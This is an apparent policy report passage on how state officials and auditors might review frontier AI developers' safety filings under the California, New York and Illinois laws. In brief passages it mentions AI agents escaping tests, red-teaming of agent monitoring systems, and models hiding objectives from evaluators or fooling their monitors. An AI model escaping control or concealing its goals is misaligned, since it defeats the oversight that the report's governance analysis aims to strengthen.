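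As a result, New York's best-qualified readers will mainly read documents already available to journalists, academics and rival companies. DIGIT might be able to share the confidential summaries with them, since the Act lets it send these to "other governmental entities" and the center, which is at a public university, may count as one. But DIGIT must restrict access to authorized personnel, so it would need to decide that the researchers qualify.

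On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A dedicated team is more likely than a general consumer protection office to notice when a framework omits a required topic, and it will know how to act on a summary that DIGIT forwards. James's office also has a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which could supply evidence missing from the filings. The RAISE Act gives the attorney general the power to sue but does not require her staff to read any of these documents.

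Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors, called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country when it was first signed. It goes further than California's law in registering developers, funding the office and letting officials share what they find, but the two laws are almost identical in which documents they require an official to read.

*New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models. However, Spangler notes that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. A successful challenge could stop the filings before DIGIT has read many of them.

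### Illinois: readers with access to the evidence

New York's original bill would also have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but MultiState reports that legislators removed the requirement during an earlier round of amendments. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and requires an independent audit of every large frontier developer each year from 2028.

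The Paypers and Infobae both describe these as compliance audits, which check whether a developer has done what it was supposed to do. If a developer had promised, for example, not to deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y, DIGIT could ask the company what X means. An auditor with access to internal material could look up the score of every model the company released that year, check whether the company had tested the final version, and find out whether engineers had switched off the safeguard for any customers.

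Auditors could also look for what a developer failed to file. Cal OES and DIGIT can't review an incident report they never received, but an auditor who reads a company's internal incident log may find an event that the company should have reported. The auditor might also learn from the log that nobody was watching the company's agents during tests, a weakness that OpenAI admitted only after the Hugging Face attack.

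However, an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed the framework it wrote has to accept the thresholds the developer chose. If a threshold is so high that no model is likely to reach it, the developer can pass every year without ever applying the safeguard tied to it. Auditors would need an outside safety standard to judge that a threshold is too high.

Annual audits are also slow. A developer can release several models between audits, and a dangerous model may be in use for most of a year before an auditor examines it. Auditors therefore can't replace someone who reads incident reports and quarterly summaries as they arrive.

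### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which deals with independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Independent verification organizations are private bodies that check AI developers' safety practices.

Both address a weakness of relying on auditors in a new field, where anyone can claim to be one. With a registry, the state and potential clients can at least see who is offering audits, and people who have seen poor work can complain about a named auditor. But officials can't establish that a listed auditor is competent without testing applicants' skills or inspecting some of their work.

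A state could reduce how much its officials have to read by approving a few trustworthy verification organizations to examine developers, while its own staff supervise those organizations. This reduces the work less for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are so few large developers. A state with five verification organizations and ten developers would supervise five organizations instead of reading ten frameworks, and supervising an organization properly might take longer than reading a framework. The stronger reason to use verification organizations is that they may have expertise and access that the state lacks.

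### How the possible readers compare

In November, California published recommendations that offer another model besides those in New York and Illinois. They would add state licensing of auditors and possibly state assignment of auditors.

| Reader | Independence | Expertise | Access to evidence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Developers must pay and can't choose another office | Compliance, technology regulation and cybersecurity so far | Filings and answers that companies volunteer | Annual report to the governor and legislature from 2028 |
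| Binghamton center | State money and private gifts | 80 experts | Public documents and released models | No duties under the RAISE Act |
| Auditors in Illinois | The developer hires and pays them | Depends on the firm | Internal material | Mainly to the client, unless officials check their work |
| Licensed auditors proposed in California | The state might assign them | The state would set a minimum | Testing during training, development and deployment | The state could revoke a license |

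Of the current and future readers under existing law, the most independent see the least information. DIGIT's staff do not depend on any one developer's goodwill, but a developer can give them just a short, reassuring summary. An Illinois auditor can examine the test results behind such a summary but has a commercial reason to interpret them favorably.

Whether a state office or an outside auditor is the better reader depends on what has gone wrong. An independent official can tell from the documents that a framework is vague or contradicts another filing, but will probably never find out if a company has broken a clear one. Even a timid auditor may feel obliged to report a clear breach, because covering it up risks blame later. Giving a client the benefit of the doubt on a difficult judgment is much less risky, so paid auditors are likely to be most useful for questions with definite answers,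 such as whether a test took place before a model's release.

### Can auditors replace an official reader?

One objection to relying on auditors is that officials can ignore an audit report as easily as they can ignore a framework. If an auditor finds a serious breach and only the developer's managers pay attention, the state is no better informed than before.

A supporter of audits could reply that most of the benefit comes before the report reaches the government. By then, somebody competent has examined the evidence and managers have had to answer questions about it. Managers may also fix a problem during the audit to keep it out of the report. This is plausible for problems that are easy to fix, such as a missing record or a test that staff forgot to repeat, but less so when the fix is to delay a valuable model. Enron continued its risky accounting after its auditor, Arthur Andersen,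 warned the directors about it.

Audit reports should at least be easy for officials to read. An auditor may spend weeks examining logs and interviewing employees, but the conclusions could fit in a few pages, and each developer would produce only one report a year. An official could read all of them in a few days and ask about any serious findings. The state would still need someone who could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, particularly if every auditor reported that the developer had complied.

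The other main objection is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that dislikes one firm's findings can hire another the next year, and auditors know this. Developers may also prefer auditors known for asking few questions, so the market could reward lenient firms even if no auditor acts dishonestly. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them hope to work with the leading developers again.

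Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, yet the SEC relies heavily on audited accounts. An audit firm has other clients and a reputation to protect, and a scandal can ruin it. These pressures are probably weaker in frontier AI for now. False accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, but a lax safety audit may look fine for years because catastrophes are rare. An auditor could therefore build a good reputation without being good at finding dangers.

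Having the state assign auditors, as California is considering, would address the conflict of interest more directly. Developers could still pay for the audits, much as they will pay for DIGIT. A state could also limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer, so that the firm gains less from keeping its client happy. Both measures become harder if only two or three firms are qualified, since the state might have to send a developer back to a previous auditor.

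Officials could also repeat part of an audit themselves. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors rechecked the hiring-tool disclosures of 32 companies that city staff had already reviewed, they found problems the staff had missed. To do this for a frontier AI audit, officials would need the auditor's report as well as the logs and test results the auditor saw. DIGIT can ask a developer for this material, but the RAISE Act gives the office no express right to inspect it.

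## What a minimal duty to review AI disclosures would change

California and New York don't require officials to read most of what developers file, and the auditors in Illinois will report mainly to the companies that hire them. A legislature could change this with a short amendment, but it would first have to answer a reasonable argument that nobody needs to read the filings.

### The case for leaving filings unread

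A filing can affect a developer even if no official opens it. The company has to describe its safeguards, and the attorney general can later hold it to that description. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" in reports about the models they use internally. They point out that SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage the risks of such use, which gives regulators a written record to use if a safety claim later proves false or incomplete.

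A supporter of passive filing could build on the paper's reasoning, although the paper does not recommend ignoring the reports and warns that their contents may be hard to verify. If the duty to write reports and the threat of a penalty already keep most companies honest, a state gets much of the benefit of disclosure while spending almost nothing.

Passive filing also keeps officials from setting rules too early. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over approvals and rigid technical requirements while the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behavior. If officials question companies' frameworks, the companies may treat the questions as unofficial rules. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed.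 SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for future laws, and some of that evidence can stay in an archive until legislators need it.

This defense works best when a company makes a clear public promise and visibly breaks it. In other cases, the record is useful only once someone looks at it, which may not happen until people have been hurt. Suppose a misleading internal-use risk summary has a 1% chance of discovery. Even if discovery always led to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Any damage to the company's reputation would also depend on discovery.

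Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* argues that SB 53's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a "continuous feedback loop". Such a loop requires someone to read the documents and respond. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "partial" on transparency because it produces plenty of disclosure but has no mechanism for checking comprehension.

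### What each duty would catch

A legislature could begin with a **completeness check**. By a set deadline, a named official would confirm that each developer had published or sent every required document and that each document covered the required topics, then record the result. This would catch missing filings. In 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). SB 53 now requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so an official with a list of developers and their releases could spot a similar omission in minutes.

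A completeness check is worth having because it takes little effort and omissions are easy to prove. But it can become box-ticking, since a company can pass it with text copied from a competitor. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico had all its required sections, yet one of them mentioned walruses, which do not live there.

An official who read every framework and internal-use risk summary at a fixed interval would catch more problems. The official would write about a page on what had changed, what was unclear, and what conflicted with the developer's other filings. Boilerplate is easier to notice when one person reads all the documents. If a summary repeated the previous quarter's text word for word, the official could ask whether the developer had assessed anything since.

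A reader without technical training would struggle with this, partly because the laws do not specify what an internal-use summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest four priorities for developers' reports, which would also give an official a good list of things to look for:

- which worrying behaviors the company monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
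- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Even a generalist could notice that a summary contains nothing about human review, but only an expert could judge whether reviewing 5% of changes is enough.

Once officials have read a framework, its developer may suggest that the state has approved it. The SEC deals with this by warning investors that its reviews do not guarantee a filing's accuracy. A state could say the same in its statute, and add that a reviewer's failure to object is no defense in court. Some people would probably still assume that the state had endorsed the framework, which is one reason to publish what the reviewer did and did not examine.

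A duty to send **written questions, with a deadline for the reply**, would address vague promises. If a company promises in its framework to pause development "as appropriate", an official could ask who decides and on what evidence. The legislature would have to require developers to answer, since neither California's law nor New York's expressly does. Lawyers might still draft an uninformative answer, but the official could point that out in a second letter. Research on SEC comment letters suggests that companies respond more to public questions, so the state could publish its letters about frameworks after a delay and keep those about internal-use summaries confidential.

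Hard questions could also discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose may have this effect, because developers might find something embarrassing. Keeping the questions confidential reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Officials could reduce it further by giving more favorable treatment to a company that reports a problem than to one that has never looked for any.

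The state could also require an official to compare each incident report with the company's framework. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and nobody notices for two days. If the company promised continuous monitoring in its framework, it may have broken the law. Otherwise, the framework has a gap that other companies' frameworks may share. US car safety officials had reports that explained a fatal defect but failed to connect them. A duty to make a specific comparison would make such failures less likely.

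This comparison requires more skill than the other duties because the official must understand how the accident happened. The "short and plain statement" in an incident report will rarely be enough, so the official would usually have to send written questions. The official must also make the comparison quickly. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers have only 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline serves little purpose if nobody reads the report for a month.

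Finally, the agency could publish **a yearly count of its reviews**, showing how many documents of each type it received, how many it read, how many questions it sent, and how many of those questions remained unanswered. The count would take a few days to compile and reveal no secrets, but it would show whether the agency was neglecting its other duties. It would not show how carefully officials read. New York City could truthfully have reported that it had reviewed 32 companies' disclosures, even though it missed most of the potential violations. A state auditor with access to the confidential filings would therefore need to reread a sample.

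The European Union has gone further than any of these duties. Stelling and colleagues explain that its AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives frameworks from developers that sign the EU's code of practice, which sets criteria the frameworks must meet. Kwon and Casper note that developers must prepare detailed reports on models they place on the EU market, while the main document for purely internal models is the more general framework. Since August 2026 the office has also had the power to evaluate models itself, so it could test a claim that Cal OES could only read. But this power does not guarantee that anyone will read each filing by a set date. Developers also decide themselves which model changes are important enough to require a new assessment.

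### What the reading would cost

No state has published an estimate of the work involved. The figures below are assumptions for a state with eight large frontier developers that each release four models a year and file a risk summary every quarter.

| Document | Number per year | Hours per document | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | 8 | 80 | 640 |
| Internal-use risk summary | 32 | 16 | 512 |
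| Transparency report | 32 | 24 | 768 |
| Critical safety incident report | 20 | 24 | 480 |
| **Total** | | | **2,400** |

If an employee works 1,700 hours a year, this comes to about 1.4 full-time staff. The two positions that California's governor requested for Cal OES would cover it if running the reporting portal left the staff enough time.

Staffing needs depend most on the number of incident reports. With 200 reports instead of 20, the total rises to 6,720 hours, or about four staff. Increasing the number of developers from eight to twelve, with 20 reports, would require only about two staff. Reports could reach 200 if California widens its definition of an incident to cover losses of control like OpenAI's. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a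 law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

The hours per document are harder to check. The best available comparison is the framework study by Stelling and colleagues, in which four researchers reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks from 12 companies, scored each company on 65 criteria, and wrote over 100,000 words explaining the 780 scores. They did not report how long this took. At 80 hours per framework, they would have had 960 hours, or about 74 minutes per score. That seems enough for careful work, and an official who did not have to justify 65 separate scores could spend some of the time comparing the framework with earlier versions and drafting questions.

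Reading the disclosures would cost little because so few companies have to file. Hiring people with the right expertise would cost more. A reviewer may need to understand both tests of biological knowledge and the monitoring of AI agents, and few people know both subjects well. A team of one or two would also lose most of its knowledge if someone left. States could hire specialists for a few weeks a year, or divide the public documents among themselves, since the same companies will publish the same frameworks for California, New York and Illinois.

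A very small team might also become too friendly with the companies. The same two officials could spend years corresponding with the same eight developers, any of which might offer them a much higher salary. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have moved between research, government and AI companies. A state could rotate reviewers between companies, have a second person read each review, and temporarily bar officials from joining a developer they had reviewed. The last measure would make it harder to recruit experts, who are already scarce.

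Reading confidential filings also creates a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open, limiting each person's access, and using secure reading rooms. Cal OES already has to store the summaries securely, so letting two vetted employees read them adds little risk. Written questions add more risk, because the answers may describe weaknesses that the summaries left out.

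Verifying a disclosure takes far more work than reading it. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours of an expert's time on part of one company's defenses, about the time budgeted in the table for seven or eight internal-use summaries. The company also has to pay for the review. Homewood and colleagues list reviewers' fees, employee interviews, and lawyers' time supervising access to documents, but do not estimate the total. Some of these costs are the same for any company, so they are hardest for smaller ones to afford.

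### How often to read

The SEC must review each listed company at least once every three years, which would be much too slow for frontier AI. If a new model became the most capable in the world about every seven weeks, the lead would change about 22 times between three-yearly reviews, about seven times between annual reviews, and about twice between quarterly reviews.

A yearly reading may still be enough for a framework, because a company can apply the same framework to many models. Homewood and colleagues also suggest a 12-month interval for the more ambitious versions of their compliance reviews, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its framework. But the official would need to reread a framework whenever the company made a material change. Otherwise a developer could weaken a promise the day after its annual review, and the agency might not notice for almost a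 year.

A model's release is a better trigger for reviewing its transparency report than a fixed date. The report is new at that point, and the official can compare it with the framework that was supposed to govern the release. A fixed date might fall months later, after the company had replaced the model.

Internal models are harder because they may have no release date. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems, and that neither California's law nor New York's defines which changes require new disclosures between reporting periods. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day deadline is easy to enforce, while reporting after significant changes may bring important news sooner. However, the second trigger requires the developer to recognize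 a significant change and admit to it, and frequent changes might lead it to rush its reports.

A state could instead require a review of each model before release. This would give the review more force, but its effect would depend on how fast officials work. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory pre-release evaluations by CAISI, the federal government's center for testing AI models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed a deadline for finishing the evaluation.

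A state agency would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If four developers released models in one week, one person would need 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, to read their transparency reports under the assumptions above. If the agency instead read reports within a month after release, it would not delay the companies, but the public would already be using the models.

### What a close reading finds

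The study by Stelling and colleagues is a good guide to what an official might learn from the frameworks. The researchers, who did the work at the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, then combined the scores. Most of the frameworks date from 2025, and some companies have revised theirs since.

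Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores rate companies against a deliberately demanding standard and do not measure the share of risks they managed. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The specific weaknesses are more useful to a reviewer than the total scores. No company scored 25% or more on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take.

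The researchers also found that some promises had weakened between versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In its August version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had set one warning level at AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024. In the next version, it removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

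Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had become less careful, had learned that its original threshold was badly chosen, or had simplified a public document while strengthening its internal rules. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published extensive reasons that critics could assess. The xAI and Google DeepMind revisions came before SB 53 took effect. The law now requires a justification for material changes, and an official who compared the two versions would know which sentences to ask about.

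The study also suggests that officials could judge frameworks to some extent before the field has agreed standards. A company that adopted the best provision among the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. A reviewer could therefore ask a developer why it lacks a commitment that a competitor has already made, without inventing a standard. The developer might have a good reason. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and companies with less capable models may find it easier to make commitments they will never have to act on.

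The scores warrant some caution. Deciding whether a passage deserves 25% or 50% is partly subjective, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Other graders have also reached different conclusions. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. If a state published official scores, companies could reasonably dispute them for months, whereas they would have much less room to dispute a question about what a sentence means.

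Outsiders already do this work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades companies' safety frameworks, with the help of an independent panel. An official reader would still be useful because these groups cannot require a company to answer them or see the internal-use summaries. The official could use their work to save time on the public documents and concentrate on the ones only the state receives.

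Proposals under discussion in California in September included having independent third parties write frontier AI companies' safety plans, Random Lengths News reported. That change could make close reading less productive. If two or three firms wrote all the plans, the plans could resemble the oil companies' spill plans, which came from one contractor and repeated the same mistakes. Readers could compare the plans more easily, but because the plans would be so similar, readers would learn little about how each company behaved.

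### What documents cannot show

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether any company followed its framework. A developer with a short framework would score badly even if its practices were excellent, and would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. A company could also earn a high mark for a clear threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that a reviewer might use. Structural information, such as published policies and organization charts, shows how a company intends to run itself. Procedural information, including internal reports, shows how it puts those intentions into practice. Interviews and outside inquiries can reveal whether employees follow the procedures. Technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems. State filings consist mostly of structural information,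 with short summaries of some of the rest, so officials could read them in full and still not know that a monitoring system was switched off.

Some claims would remain uncertain even if officials could test the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hid its objective during testing would produce the same results as a model without a hidden objective. Even if the developer ran the tests properly and reported them honestly, someone reading the disclosure would not know which kind of model it was.

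Tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't or won't. Examining the model's internal calculations may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple tools that did this caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of its honest ones. But independent evaluators rarely get the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the question alone. Their position paper may overstate the problem for SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they manage risks but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

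This limit will matter more if states take on stronger powers. According to the Governor of California, the state's November recommendations would let it order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. An official who had read a company's filings would know which safeguards it claimed to have, but would need independent evidence before relying on them in such a decision.

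There are early signs that companies will provide some of that evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models in a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. The companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

Reading can still reveal that evidence does not exist. An official could ask a developer whether it has ever tested its internal models' ability to fool the systems that monitor them. If the developer says yes, someone would need to inspect the results. But a company has little reason to falsely say no, so the official would learn of a serious gap from that answer alone.
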